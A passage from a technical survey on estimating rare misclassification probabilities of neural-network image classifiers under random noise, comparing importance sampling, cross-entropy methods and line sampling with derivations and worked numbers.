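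*Monte-Carlo acceleration* (2017), on importance sampling for engineering systems that change over time, treats weight degeneracy as a symptom of slow convergence and recommends increasing the sample size until the degeneracy fades. The paper also warns that the absence of degeneracy does not prove convergence. If the proposal is pushed too far into the failure region, the sample can miss the draws that would have revealed the problem. It then underestimates both the probability and the variance, which makes the confidence interval narrow but wrong.

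### How many draws a flat boundary needs

For the half-space, the variance has an exact formula. The mean square of one contribution is the average of 1{s ≥ 0}w² under the proposal. Since wq = φ, this equals the average of 1{s ≥ 0}w under the true noise:

M = ∫ 1{u·x ≥ β} exp(−c·x + ‖c‖²/2) φ(x) dx.

Completing the square gives exp(−c·x)φ(x) = exp(‖c‖²/2)φ(x + c), and φ(x + c) is the density of a Gaussian centred on −c. Under that Gaussian, u·x has mean −u·c and variance 1, so it reaches β with probability Φ(−(β + u·c)). Therefore

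M = exp(‖c‖²) Φ(−(β + u·c)).

With c = 0 this is Φ(−β) = p, as it should be for crude Monte Carlo. With c at the design point, ‖c‖² = β² and u·c = β, and the relative second moment is

exp(β²) Φ(−2β)/Φ(−β)².

For large β, Φ(−β) is close to exp(−β²/2)/(β√(2π)). Substituting this for both probabilities cancels the exponentials and leaves β√(π/2). The number of draws therefore grows in proportion to β, rather than to 1/p as in crude Monte Carlo.

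| Failure probability p | Relative second moment | Draws for 10% precision | Crude Monte Carlo draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4.5 | 350 | 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.4 | 540 | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 7.9 | 690 | 10¹¹ |
| 10⁻¹² | 9.1 | 810 | 10¹⁴ |

These numbers come from the exact formula for a perfectly flat boundary and an exact design point, not from measurements on a network. The formula does not depend on the number of pixels, so the 540 draws would suffice for a small grey image or a large colour photograph.

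The remaining variance comes from a mismatch along u. About half the draws fall short of the boundary and contribute nothing. The rest cross it by 0.8 on average, while real noise that causes errors at p = 10⁻⁶ crosses it by only 0.2. The overshoot of real noise shrinks roughly as 1/β, so the mismatch slowly gets worse as β grows. Placing the centre slightly beyond the boundary reduces the variance a little, but at p = 10⁻⁶ the best position saves only about three of the 540 draws.

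### When the boundary is not flat

A weaker condition than flatness is enough to keep the weights small. Suppose the whole failure region lies beyond the tangent plane at the design point, as it does when the region is convex. Then c·x is at least β² for every failing x, so no error can have a weight above exp(−β²/2). Since M is the average of 1{s ≥ 0}w under the true noise, M is at most p exp(−β²/2), and the relative second moment is at most

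exp(−β²/2)/p.

For a flat boundary at p = 10⁻⁶ this limit is about 12, roughly twice the exact value.

*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) bases its importance sampling on dominating points, a concept from large-deviations theory closely related to this condition. The method finds these points by solving a series of mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. It handles fully connected layers, ReLU units and normalisation, among other components. Solving such a program exactly avoids the local minima where an attack can get stuck, but can require a great deal of computation for a large network.

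If part of the failure region lies on the near side of the tangent plane, some errors have much larger weights. With β = 4.75, a failing point whose component along u is only 2 has a weight of about 6. One such error in 10,000 draws would raise the estimate from 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁴. The estimator is still sound, because errors that close to ordinary noise may make p much larger than FORM predicts. But until the sample includes such an error, nothing in it indicates that they exist.

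The linear classifier with 784 equally weighted pixels and uniform noise shows the effect of many small curvatures. FORM overestimated its failure probability by a factor of 280. When the proposal is centred on the design point, at distance 3.45, only about 8% of the draws are errors, because the boundary bends away from the tangent plane in every sideways direction. The relative second moment is roughly 33, so 10% precision takes about 3,200 draws. This is six times as many as a flat boundary would need, but a few thousand forward passes take little computation and remove the 280-fold error.

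Curvature of the boundary may be one reason the method becomes harder to use on large images. Tit and Furon acknowledge that their method cannot handle data with as many dimensions as ImageNet photographs. With a proposal N(c, I) and a flat boundary, the variance does not depend on the number of pixels, so that number alone cannot be the cause. If the boundary is curved, however, small bends can add up over 150,000 coordinates.

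### The width of the proposal

It is tempting to make the proposal a little wider than the true noise, so that it covers more of the failure region. In image dimensions this is a serious mistake. Let the proposal be N(c, τ²I), with standard deviation τ in every direction, and consider a direction y that has no influence on whether the classifier errs. Its contribution to the relative second moment is a factor of

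∫ φ(y)²/q(y) dy = τ²/√(2τ² − 1),

where φ and q are now the one-dimensional densities. The factor is exactly 1 at τ = 1 and larger at every other width. At τ = 1/√2 or below it is infinite. For τ = 1.1 it is 1.0154, which looks harmless, but the half-space in 784 dimensions has 783 such directions and their factors multiply.

| Proposal width τ | Factor from 783 directions |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 × 10⁹ |
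| 0.95 | 99 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 |
| 1.00 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 1.2 |
| 1.05 | 30 |
| 1.10 | 1.6 × 10⁵ |

With the direction along u included, widening the proposal by 10%, to a width of 1.1, gives a relative second moment of about 1.1 million at p = 10⁻⁶. This is slightly worse than crude Monte Carlo, so the widening removes all the benefit of finding the design point.

Counting errors would not reveal the problem, because half of the draws are still errors, as with τ = 1. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) warns that an overly spread proposal wastes samples in irrelevant regions. This describes the problem well in a few dimensions, but in 784 the damage comes from the weights. The length of the true noise varies by only about 0.7 around 28, so the noise lies in a thin shell. Noise that is 10% wider lies in a shell of radius about 31, and the two shells hardly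 overlap. For a typical draw, the 783 irrelevant directions reduce the weight to about 1/2,000 of its average value. The average depends on rare, unusually short draws, and most samples of moderate size contain too few of them, so the estimate is usually too low.

The width must be correct to within roughly 1/√(2d) to keep the factor below about 3, which means within 2.5% for a 28 × 28 grey image and 0.2% for a 224 × 224 colour image. For the colour image, a proposal 1% too wide multiplies the relative second moment by 5 × 10¹².

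Au and Beck (2003), in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions*, studied when importance sampling is applicable to structures with many uncertain parameters, mainly standard Gaussian ones. They found that proposals centred on design points remain applicable if their covariance matrix does not deviate significantly from the identity matrix. The proposal N(c, I) meets this condition exactly, and the table shows roughly how much deviation is significant for images.

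Au and Beck also suggest that proposals built from random pre-samples are generally not applicable in high dimensions. These methods collect failing points by simulation, then place a small distribution around each one. A failing point found at random has the right component along u, but its 783 components perpendicular to u are random, with a combined length of about 28. Shifting the centre by v in a direction that does not affect failure multiplies the relative second moment by exp(v²). Over the 783 directions, this gives a factor of about exp(783), or 10³⁴⁰. The design point avoids this because, for a flat boundary, its components perpendicular to u are all zero.

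### Learning the proposal: the cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method needs no attack and no gradient. It chooses a family of distributions, such as all Gaussians, and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal, the true noise density restricted to the failure region. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the ideal density and the fitted one. The ideal density itself does not change during the fit, so minimising the divergence means maximising

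E[1{s(X) ≥ 0} ln q(X; v)]

over the parameters v of the family, where X is true noise. For Gaussians the solution is simple: the best centre is the mean of all the noise vectors that cause errors, and the best covariance is their covariance.

When errors are very rare, these averages are as hard to measure as p itself, so the method works in rounds. Each round draws from the latest proposal, weights the draws, and fits the next proposal to the highest-scoring ones, even if none is an error. The target moves closer to real errors with each round.

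Fitting only to the highest scores discards most of the draws. Gao and Karniadakis describe an improved version, ICE, that uses them all by replacing the indicator 1{s(x) ≥ 0} with the smooth function Φ(s(x)/η). For example, a noisy image with a score of −2.5 counts as 0.16 of an error at η = 2.5 and as practically nothing at η = 0.25.

1. Start with a broad proposal, a large η and N draws.
2. Compute the ratios 1{s ≥ 0}/Φ(s/η) for the draws. If their coefficient of variation is small enough, the smooth target is close to the real one and the search ends.
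3. Otherwise choose a smaller η, so that the coefficient of variation of the new weights is close to a preset value.
4. Fit the next proposal to the weighted draws, draw N new vectors from it and return to step 2.
5. After the last round, compute the ordinary importance sampling estimate from the final draws.

### Why fitting a covariance fails for images

For a half-space in 784 dimensions, the ideal covariance is the identity except along u, where the variance is smaller because the errors lie in a narrow layer. But the method has to estimate all 784 × 785/2 = 307,720 free entries of a general covariance matrix.

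With fewer draws than coordinates, the fitted Gaussian has zero width in some directions and misses almost the entire failure region. With more draws, it has some width in every direction, but random errors make it too wide in some and too narrow in others. Random matrix theory puts the smallest fitted variance near (1 − √(d/n))² for n equally weighted failing draws in d dimensions. The estimator's variance is finite only if this value exceeds ½, which takes about 9,100 failing draws for d = 784. Even then, the errors in the fitted widths multiply the relative second moment by roughly exp(d²/(2n)) or more. Reducing this factor to about 3 takes about 300,000 failing draws for d = 784 and about ten billion for a 224 × 224 colour image.

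In practice, the method probably needs more draws than that, because their weights are uneven and each round inherits the errors of the previous one. This would be consistent with the method's failure on the half-space benchmark in only 100 dimensions. Gao and Karniadakis also report that in high dimensions Gaussian proposals collapse onto a thin shell and become numerically unstable. *Robust Covariance Adaptation in Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2018) points out that existing methods do not guarantee a stable covariance update. It makes each update depend on the local effective sample size, a measure of how many equally weighted draws the weighted ones are equivalent to. This prevents bad updates but cannot supply the information about the covariance that the draws lack.

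Fitting only the centre, with the covariance fixed at the identity, is much easier, but the fitted centre still has sampling error. With n equally weighted failing draws, this error multiplies the relative second moment by about exp(d/n). For d = 784, the factor is 2,500 with 100 draws and 2.2 with 1,000. An attack avoids this error by using gradients to find the centre.

Other proposals reduce the number of parameters without fixing the whole covariance. Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020) adapt the cross-entropy method to problems where only a few directions influence failure. They fit the proposal in those directions and keep the true noise distribution in all the others, which therefore contribute a factor of exactly 1 to the importance weight. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* uses mixtures of probabilistic principal component analysers.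 Each component is a Gaussian with a few freely fitted directions and one common width for all the rest. Because every remaining coordinate contributes to the estimate of that width, 100 equally weighted draws in 784 dimensions would determine it to about 0.25%, well within the 2.5% limit. Both approaches depend on the number of directions that influence failure, which may not be small for a neural network with thousands of kinks in its boundary.

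ICE separates the direction of the noise vector from its length. The direction follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which concentrates around a preferred direction on the sphere, and the length follows a two-parameter Nakagami distribution. This family needs about as many parameters as there are coordinates, rather than half the square of that number. It also includes the standard Gaussian as a special case, so it can match the thin shell exactly. Errors in the preferred direction still matter. In the half-space with β = 4.75, typical failing noise points about 80 degrees from u, so a fit has to estimate u from vectors almost perpendicular to it.

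### What the safe variant changes

A fitted proposal can also have tails that are too light, as the half-space at p = 10⁻⁶ again shows, this time in one dimension. The noise beyond the boundary has mean 4.95 and standard deviation 0.19, and the best-fitting Gaussian matches both. Its density falls so quickly that the weights grow without limit far beyond the boundary, and the estimator has infinite variance. This does little practical harm here, because the part of the failure region that a few thousand draws would miss holds only about 1% of p. The missing part could be much larger in a more irregular region.

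Gao and Karniadakis's variant, Safe-ICE, adds a heavy-tailed component to the proposal, with a von Mises–Fisher distribution for the direction and an inverse Nakagami distribution for the length. This component produces some very long vectors, so the weights of such vectors stay moderate. Its share of the draws is large in the early rounds, when the method is still looking for failures, and then decreases along a cosine curve.

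The safety comes from a bound on the weights. If a component with density h has share λ in the proposal q, then q is at least λh, and no weight can exceed φ/(λh). If that component is the true noise distribution and its share is 10%, for example, no weight can exceed 10. The relative second moment is then at most 10/p, so the method needs at most about ten times as many draws as crude Monte Carlo, however badly the other components fit. That guarantee helps little at p = 10⁻¹². Safe-ICE instead uses a heavy-tailed component, which reaches distant failures more often than the true noise does.

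Safe-ICE also determines the number of components during fitting, whereas ICE requires the user to choose it in advance without knowing how many separate failure regions there are. Safe-ICE starts with more components than it is likely to need, and Gao and Karniadakis found 20 to be enough. A penalty in the fitting step then shrinks the mixture weights of redundant components, and the method deletes any component whose weight reaches zero.

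In Gao and Karniadakis's numerical experiments, Safe-ICE converged faster than ICE and gave more accurate estimates, especially for extremely small probabilities. In high dimensions, heavy tails in the length reduce sampling efficiency much less than extra width in every coordinate, because the length is a single number. But they do not help find the right direction among 784 or 150,528 coordinates, which remains the hard part for images. If the classifier is differentiable, its gradient provides that direction, so N(c, I) is the more natural first choice. Cross-entropy methods are more attractive when the gradient is missing or masked, since they need only the scores.

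## Line sampling along an important direction

Line sampling uses only the direction of the design point, not its distance. It follows many lines parallel to it towards the boundary, measures the distance to the boundary on each, and converts that distance into a probability with the normal distribution function Φ, instead of counting errors among single noise vectors.

### The algorithm

The important direction α is a unit vector in standard normal space that ideally points from the origin to the design point. Once α is fixed, the method works as follows.

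1. Draw a standard Gaussian vector X.
2. Remove its component along α, which leaves the base point X⊥ = X − (α·X)α.
3. Search along the line X⊥ + tα for the distance t = c at which the score s changes from negative to positive.
4. Record Φ(−c), or 0 if the line never reaches the boundary.
5. Repeat for N lines and average:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ Φ(−cᵢ).

Suppose three lines meet the boundary at distances 4.3, 4.75 and 5.2. They contribute 8.5 × 10⁻⁶, 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, which average 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Three crude Monte Carlo draws would almost certainly all be zero.

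Many derivations rotate the coordinate axes so that one points along α. Papaioannou and Straub (2020) point out in *Combination line sampling for structural reliability analysis* that the subtraction in step 2 makes the rotation unnecessary. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the rotation matrix would have 23 billion entries, while the subtraction needs one dot product.

### Why the average is unbiased

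Any noise vector splits into a base point and a position on the line through it: X = X⊥ + Tα, where T = α·X. T is a standard Gaussian variable, and it is independent of X⊥ because perpendicular components of a standard Gaussian vector are independent. Let h(X⊥) be the probability of an error when the base point is fixed and only T is random. Averaging over all base points gives the failure probability:

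p = E[h(X⊥)].

If the classifier errs exactly when t ≥ c, then h = P(T ≥ c) = Φ(−c), the value recorded in step 4. Each line therefore gives the exact failure probability conditional on the other coordinates, and only the choice of base points is random. This argument doesn't use the design point, so the estimate is unbiased for any α chosen before the draws, provided the search finds every crossing.

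The same split shows what the method gains. If I is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the variance of one crude Monte Carlo draw is

Var(I) = Var(h) + E[h(1 − h)].

Line sampling keeps the first term and removes the second, which can't be negative, so its variance per line is never larger than crude Monte Carlo's variance per draw. The two are equal when α runs parallel to a flat boundary, because every line then lies entirely on one side and h is 0 or 1. Line sampling is the worse choice in that case, since each line takes several model calls and a crude draw takes one.

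The half-space with α = u is the other extreme. The score on every line is t − β, so every line meets the boundary at c = β and contributes Φ(−β). One line therefore gives the exact probability, whereas importance sampling needed 540 draws for 10% precision at p = 10⁻⁶. Two model calls are enough to find c, because the score is linear in t and two values determine a linear function.

If α points to the design point, the line through the origin (base point 0) crosses the boundary at distance β and contributes Φ(−β), which is the FORM estimate. Line sampling adds parallel lines beside it, and the spread of their distances to the boundary shows how far the boundary departs from the flat one that FORM assumes. Papaioannou and Straub report that Hohenbichler and Rackwitz originally developed the method in 1988 to compute a correction factor for FORM.

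*Reliability of structures in high dimensions, part I* (Koutsourelakis, Pradlwarter and Schueller, 2004) developed line sampling into a standalone simulation method for structures with many random variables. Its companion paper, *Reliability of structures in high dimensions. Part II. Theoretical validation* (Koutsourelakis, 2004), proved the convergence rates.

Line sampling depends on the Gaussian distribution more than importance sampling does. Chiron (2023), in *Estimation de probabilité de défaillance et de sa sensibilité locale*, notes that the method hardly extends to other elliptical distributions, because their coordinates depend on one another even when they are uncorrelated. This is not a problem for classifiers as long as the noise map starts from Gaussian variables.

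### Lines that cross the boundary more than once

A line may leave the failure region again, or meet another one further out. If the classifier errs for t between a₁ and b₁, between a₂ and b₂, and so on, the line's contribution is

h = Σⱼ [Φ(bⱼ) − Φ(aⱼ)],

where the last b may be infinite and the first a may be minus infinity. OpenTURNS's *LineSampling*, the documentation of a routine in a software library for uncertainty calculations, derives the estimator in this general form. As an example, suppose a line fails between 4.7 and 5.2 and again beyond 6. Its contribution is 1.20 × 10⁻⁶, while the first crossing alone would give 1.30 × 10⁻⁶, or 8% too much.

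In code, it is better to compute each term as Φ(−aⱼ) − Φ(−bⱼ) than as the mathematically equal Φ(bⱼ) − Φ(aⱼ). Φ(4.75) is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic, which is common for neural networks, loses much of the precision in the second form.

The search must also cover the −α direction, because noise can push the image either way along the line. de Angelis, Patelli and Beer (2014), in *Advanced Line Sampling for Efficient Robust Reliability Analysis*, use only the crossing nearest to the base point and record Φ(−|c|). They say that this can only overestimate a line's failure probability, since the line may re-enter the safe region beyond c. That holds if the line has no failures on the opposite side, which the formula would leave out. It also requires a correctly classified base point. If the base point fails and the boundary lies at c = −0.5, the line's failure probability is 0.69, but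 Φ(−|c|) gives 0.31. Such base points are rare when p is small. If each line crosses the boundary once, a line with a failing base point has a failure probability of at least ½, so at most a fraction 2p of the lines can have one.

### A worked run

An example with two variables, OpenTURNS's *Estimate a probability using Line Sampling*, shows how much the opposite direction can matter. In the notation used here, the system fails when

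|x₁ + x₂|/√2 ≥ 2.5 + 0.1(x₁ − x₂)².

Two curved boundaries lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance 2.5. The design points lie on the diagonal, so the important direction is α = (0.707, 0.707).

For example, the draw X = (1.2, −0.4) has a component of 0.566 along α, and subtracting it leaves the base point (0.8, −0.8). Moving along α keeps x₁ − x₂ at 1.6, so the line crosses the boundaries at c = 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.6² = 2.756 and at −2.756. Each crossing adds Φ(−2.756) = 0.00293, and the line contributes 0.00585.

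OpenTURNS drew lines until the estimated coefficient of variation fell below 5%.

| Search | Lines | Estimate of p | Reported coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ways, fixed α | 81 | 8.19 × 10⁻³ | 4.99% |
| Along +α only, fixed α | 81 | 4.10 × 10⁻³ | 4.99% |
| Both ways, α updated | 80 | 8.25 × 10⁻³ | 4.97% |

Papaioannou and Straub use one of the two boundaries as a test case and give its failure probability as 4.21 × 10⁻³, so the true value for both is 8.42 × 10⁻³. The two-way searches came within 3% of this value. The one-way search missed half the probability but had the same coefficient of variation, because leaving out the second boundary halves every line's contribution, and therefore both the estimate and its standard deviation. A small coefficient of variation shows that the lines agree with one another, but it is unaffected by crossings that the search missed on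 every line.

Crude Monte Carlo would need about 47,000 draws for the same precision. The gap widens at smaller probabilities. The OpenTURNS test *t_LineSampling_std.py* includes a cantilever beam with a failure probability of 4.58 × 10⁻⁷ and allows at most 1,000 lines to estimate it with a target coefficient of variation of 5%. Crude Monte Carlo would need almost 900 million draws to reach that target.

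### Finding the crossing

The distance c has to be accurate, because Φ(−c) falls steeply. A small error e in c changes the contribution by a fraction of about e φ(c)/Φ(−c), where φ is the standard normal density. At c = 4.75 the ratio φ(c)/Φ(−c) is 4.95, so an error of 0.01 changes the contribution by about 5%. At c = 7.03, where p is near 10⁻¹², the same error changes it by 7%.

Bisection is the most robust search. It starts with an interval whose ends have scores of opposite sign, evaluates the middle and keeps the half that contains the sign change. Starting from the interval [0, 8], nine halvings leave a width of 0.016, so the midpoint is within 0.008 of a crossing. Including the two end points, this takes 11 model calls per line. Stopping the search at 8 misses a probability of at most 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ on each line.

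Taking the failing end of the last interval as c would make every distance too long, by 0.008 on average, and lower the estimate by about 4%. Sampling more lines would not reduce this error. Linear interpolation between the last two scores removes most of it without another call to the network.

Interpolation and gradients can reach the crossing faster. The secant method draws a straight line through the last two scores and moves to the point where that line reaches zero, using one call per step. Newton's method uses the slope of the score along the sampling line, α·∇s, and moves from t to t − s/(α·∇s). If a gradient counts as two calls, a Newton step takes twice as many calls as a secant step. On a smooth score, two secant steps gain more accuracy than one Newton step, so Newton's method is rarely worth using here unless it has a very good starting point.

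Like HLRF, both methods can jump far away where the score is nearly flat. Keeping an interval with a sign change and falling back on bisection prevents this. Brent's method, one of the solvers that OpenTURNS's *Directional Simulation* describes, does this by combining bisection with secant steps and quadratic interpolation. De Angelis and colleagues say that line sampling usually takes 6 to 8 model calls per line, evaluating the score at a fixed series of distances and interpolating between them.

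Each of these searches finds only one crossing. For lines that may have several, OpenTURNS offers three strategies that differ in how much of the line they examine. "RiskyAndFast" compares the sign of the score only at the start and at the far end. "MediumSafe" moves outwards in steps, stops at the first sign change and treats everything beyond it as failure. "SafeAndSlow" continues to the far end and refines the location of every sign change it finds.

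Even the most thorough strategy can step over a narrow failure region. One of the library's tests has a region only 0.02 wide along each line, so it uses a step of 0.01 to make sure the search finds the region. Covering a distance of 8 then takes 800 steps. In this test, treating everything beyond the first crossing as failure would overestimate the failure probability more than tenfold.

On a GPU, the number of successive batches may matter more than the number of calls. The lines are independent, so one batch can hold the next trial point of every line. Bisection on 100 lines then takes 1,100 calls in ten batches. Two rounds of 22 evenly spaced interior points per line reach the same accuracy in only two batches, but take 4,600 calls. A grid from −8 to 8 with a step of 0.1 takes 161 calls per line and detects every failing stretch longer than 0.1 on either side of the origin within that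 range. For 100 lines that is 16,100 calls, which take less than two seconds at 10,000 calls a second.

### The score of a ReLU network along a line

The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear in the pixels, so under Gaussian noise the score is piecewise linear along any line in standard normal space. Clipping adds breakpoints but keeps the score piecewise linear. Under uniform noise, the score is curved because the map from standard normal space to the noise is nonlinear.

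Kinks make a single interpolation unreliable. Suppose the score is −0.25 at t = 4.5, rises with slope 1 to zero at t = 4.75, and then rises with slope 2 to 0.5 at t = 5. Linear interpolation between the two ends puts the crossing at 4.667, which makes the line's contribution 50% too high. The score at 4.667 is actually −0.083. A secant through this point and the one at 4.5 reaches zero at exactly 4.75, because the score is linear from 4.5 to 4.75. In general, a secant through any two points in the same linear piece as the crossing gives its exact location.

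Crossings can also be computed exactly, without a search. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents ExactLine, an algorithm that follows a line through the network layer by layer and splits it wherever a unit switches on or off. Every logit is linear between two splits, so one linear equation per wrong class finds where that class has the same logit as the original class. Solving these equations on every piece gives all the crossings on the line, however narrow the failure region, which meets the condition for an unbiased estimate.

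For l layers of d ReLU units, the paper's upper limit on the number of pieces grows as dˡ. In practice most units stay on or stay off along the whole line, and the algorithm often takes only seconds per line for networks with more than 60,000 units. That is still much slower than a dozen forward passes, so the best use for ExactLine is probably to check a handful of lines for any crossings that the ordinary search missed.

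### Choosing the direction

The choice of α doesn't bias the estimate, but it largely determines the variance. If α is far from the direction of the design point, c varies widely from line to line, and a few short distances dominate the average.

The direction that takes the least computation to find is the gradient of s at the origin. De Angelis and colleagues describe it as the common starting point in engineering, where computing a gradient can take a lot of computation. In their tests with 4 to 500 variables, standard line sampling used 210 calls plus n + 1 more for n variables, and n + 1 is the number of calls needed to compute a gradient by perturbing each variable in turn. With 500 variables, the gradient accounts for 501 of the 711 calls. For a neural network, the gradient takes only two calls, whatever the number of pixels, because automatic differentiation makes it readily available,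 as Tit and colleagues point out.

If the boundary is flat and the noise is Gaussian without clipping, this gradient points exactly at the design point. Chiron warns that using the gradient this way assumes that it is roughly constant and that there is only one important direction. For a classifier, the gradient can also point towards a class whose boundary is not the nearest, like "dog" in the earlier example.

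*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* used the gradient direction in a similar way on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. 

This 2015 paper used a line search along the gradient of the loss to find the smallest perturbation that changed each prediction, then used the distances to estimate the error rate under Gaussian noise. This amounts to line sampling with one line per image, drawn through the clean image. A single line can't show whether the boundary is curved, and the method estimates an average over the test set, not p for a single image.

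An adversarial attack gives a better direction when the boundary bends. Dividing the attack's end point x by its length gives α = x/‖x‖. DeepFool's final 2% overshoot changes only the length of x, so it does not affect α. A few HLRF steps can reduce any sideways error in x, which would change α.

Line sampling works for uniform noise in a ball even though there is no design point. The noise map divides the Gaussian vector by its length, so every positive multiple of a failing vector gives the same failing image. Failing points therefore exist arbitrarily close to the origin, and none is the closest. Line sampling can instead take its direction from an attack in pixel space, with zeros for the two extra coordinates. For a flat boundary in pixel space with d = 784 and p = 10⁻⁶, c then varies by only 2.5% between lines, and about 40 lines give 10% precision.

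Without gradients, the normalised mean of failing noise vectors can serve as α, but in 784 dimensions this takes many vectors. For the half-space with β = 4.75, averaging 100 of them reduces the random part perpendicular to u from length 28 to 2.8. The component along u stays at 4.95, so α is about 30 degrees off. Averaging 1,000 reduces the error to about 10 degrees, but crude Monte Carlo would need a billion draws to collect that many failures at p = 10⁻⁶. Koutsourelakis and colleagues combined line sampling with Markov chains, which can find more failures by moving from one failing point to others nearby.

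### Updating the direction during the run

De Angelis and colleagues developed advanced line sampling to use fewer model calls and to correct a poor initial choice of the important direction α. The method processes neighbouring lines one after another and starts each Newton search at the distance found on the previous line. Whenever it finds a crossing closer to the origin than all earlier ones, it redirects α towards that crossing.

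In their tests with two variables, advanced line sampling took 59 to 67 calls where standard line sampling took 210, at probabilities from about 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁷. On a finite-element model of a six-storey building with 244 random variables, standard line sampling used 30 lines and 180 calls to estimate a failure probability of 1.30 × 10⁻⁴, with a coefficient of variation of 7.6%. Advanced line sampling gave 1.42 × 10⁻⁴ after 62 calls, with a coefficient of variation of 9.2%. It would need about 91 calls to match the 7.6%, so at equal precision it saves about half the calls rather than two thirds.

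Their pseudocode has a problem: it computes all base points once, perpendicular to the initial α, and keeps them after α changes. A base point can then have a component along the new α, in which case Φ(−c) is no longer the line's failure probability. Papaioannou and Straub avoid this by drawing a new vector for every line and removing its component along the current α. Each line's expected contribution is then p, regardless of the results from earlier lines, so the plain average over a fixed number of lines stays unbiased.

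The plain average still gives the lines from the poor early directions as much weight as the later ones. Papaioannou and Straub's combination line sampling uses the same lines and the same model calls, but weights the estimates from the different directions. If Nₖ lines used the direction αₖ, and the boundary lies at distance dₖ from the origin along αₖ, the weight of that group is proportional to

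Nₖ Φ(−dₖ).

Suppose the first 10 lines used a direction with d = 5.5 and the next 40 used one with d = 4.75. The plain average gives the first 10 a combined weight of 20%, while combination line sampling gives them 0.5%.

The combined estimate has the smallest variance when each group's weight is proportional to Nₖ divided by the variance of a single line's contribution under αₖ. The per-line variance is unknown, and Papaioannou and Straub advise against estimating it from the same lines. A group whose estimate happens to be low tends to have a low sample variance too, so it would get too much weight and pull the combined estimate down.

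Their own weights also depend on the samples, but their proof of unbiasedness treats the weights as fixed. The estimator is the sum of all contributions, each multiplied by Φ(−dₖ) for its direction, divided by the sum of those factors. The expected numerator is exactly p times the expected denominator, but the mean of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the means. The resulting bias should be small once there are many lines.

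They compared the methods on three problems. One is the single curved boundary from the worked run, with initial directions 45 and 18 degrees away from the design point. Another has six random variables and a rapidly oscillating term in the score, with p = 5.29 × 10⁻⁴. The table gives the coefficients of variation over 500 runs.

| Problem | Lines | Standard | Advanced | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
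| Curved boundary, α 45° off | 20 | – | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Curved boundary, α 45° off | 50 | – | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Curved boundary, α 18° off | 50 | – | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Oscillating score | 80 | 1.02 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Oscillating score | 150 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The weights help most when the initial direction is poor. In the oscillating problem, the small ripples dominated the gradient at the origin and gave four of its six components the wrong sign. A classifier's gradient at the clean image could also give a poor initial direction if it reflects small local features of the score rather than its overall slope.

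The remaining problem is a vibrating system with p = 4.08 × 10⁻⁵ and three variables in the line sampling step. With 50 lines, the middle 80% of the estimates ranged from 2.92 to 4.68 × 10⁻⁵ for advanced line sampling and from 3.47 to 4.40 × 10⁻⁵ for combination line sampling. With fewer lines, the plain average was sometimes far too high because a line along a poor early direction happened to meet the boundary at a short distance.

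An update can also make the direction worse. In the OpenTURNS run with updating, α initially pointed almost exactly at the design point, and the first update turned it 25 degrees away. The program presumably compared the crossings on the sampled lines only with one another, not with the design point FORM had already found. Later updates brought α back to within a degree of the diagonal, sometimes pointing at the opposite boundary, and the final estimate was still good.

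Updating α achieves practically nothing for images. Papaioannou and Straub say that both adaptive methods help only in moderate dimensions, and the distances involved explain why. An update happens only if a line crosses the boundary closer to the origin than the crossing along α, which is at 4.75 for a good direction and at 6.7 for one that is 45 degrees off a flat boundary. In 784 dimensions a base point lies about 28 from the origin, so the crossing on its line is at least that far away. α therefore has to be good from the start for an image classifier, and the calls are better used on the attack that finds it.

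## How the two estimators converge and what they cost

Importance sampling and line sampling both average N independent contributions, so their errors shrink as 1/√N, as in crude Monte Carlo. If R is the relative second moment of one contribution, the coefficient of variation is √((R − 1)/N), and 10% precision requires N = 100(R − 1) samples. The comparison therefore depends on R and on the number of model calls per sample. If the search for the design point takes A calls, importance sampling needs A + N calls in total and line sampling needs A + mN, where m is the number of calls needed to find the crossing on one line.

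Bisection needed 11 calls per line in the earlier example, though de Angelis and colleagues report that 6 to 8 is usual. Papaioannou and Straub used five in their vibrating-system example, fitting a quadratic through the five scores on each line because the scores were noisy. The figures below are based on m = 5 calls per line, which is on the low side and favours line sampling.

A long search can make the choice of estimator almost irrelevant to the total number of calls. After a Carlini–Wagner attack of 18,000 calls, using 540 calls for sampling instead of 5 raises the total by only 3%. After ten HLRF steps, which take 20 calls, it raises the total from 25 to 560.

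The numbers in the next two subsections are original calculations from the formulas shown, not published measurements. They cover a flat boundary with a wrong direction and a curved boundary with the right direction.

### A wrong direction

For the half-space with p = 10⁻⁶, β = 4.75. Suppose the search returns a direction at an angle θ to the true direction u. Line sampling uses this direction as α. Importance sampling puts its centre c where this direction meets the boundary, at a distance β/cos θ from the origin.

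For importance sampling, the mean square of one contribution is exp(‖c‖²)Φ(−(β + u·c)), as for any centre. The centre is on the boundary, so u·c is still β. But ‖c‖² has grown from β² to β²/cos²θ, which equals β² + β²tan²θ. The wrong direction therefore multiplies R by

exp(β²tan²θ).

For line sampling, the mean square of Φ(−c), where c is now the distance to the crossing, has a simple interpretation. It is the probability that two positions drawn independently on the same random line both cause errors. The component along u is a standard Gaussian variable at each position. The two positions share the base point, which supplies a fraction sin²θ of the variance, and the rest is independent. Their correlation is therefore sin²θ, and

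R = Φ₂(−β, −β; sin²θ)/Φ(−β)²,

where Φ₂(a, b; ρ) is the probability that two standard Gaussian variables with correlation ρ fall below a and b. At θ = 0 they are independent, R is 1 and the variance is zero.

Papaioannou and Straub derive the same expression but mistakenly print the correlation as 1 − cos θ, when the variables they define have correlation sin²θ. At 10 degrees, the printed version would give 44 lines instead of 105.

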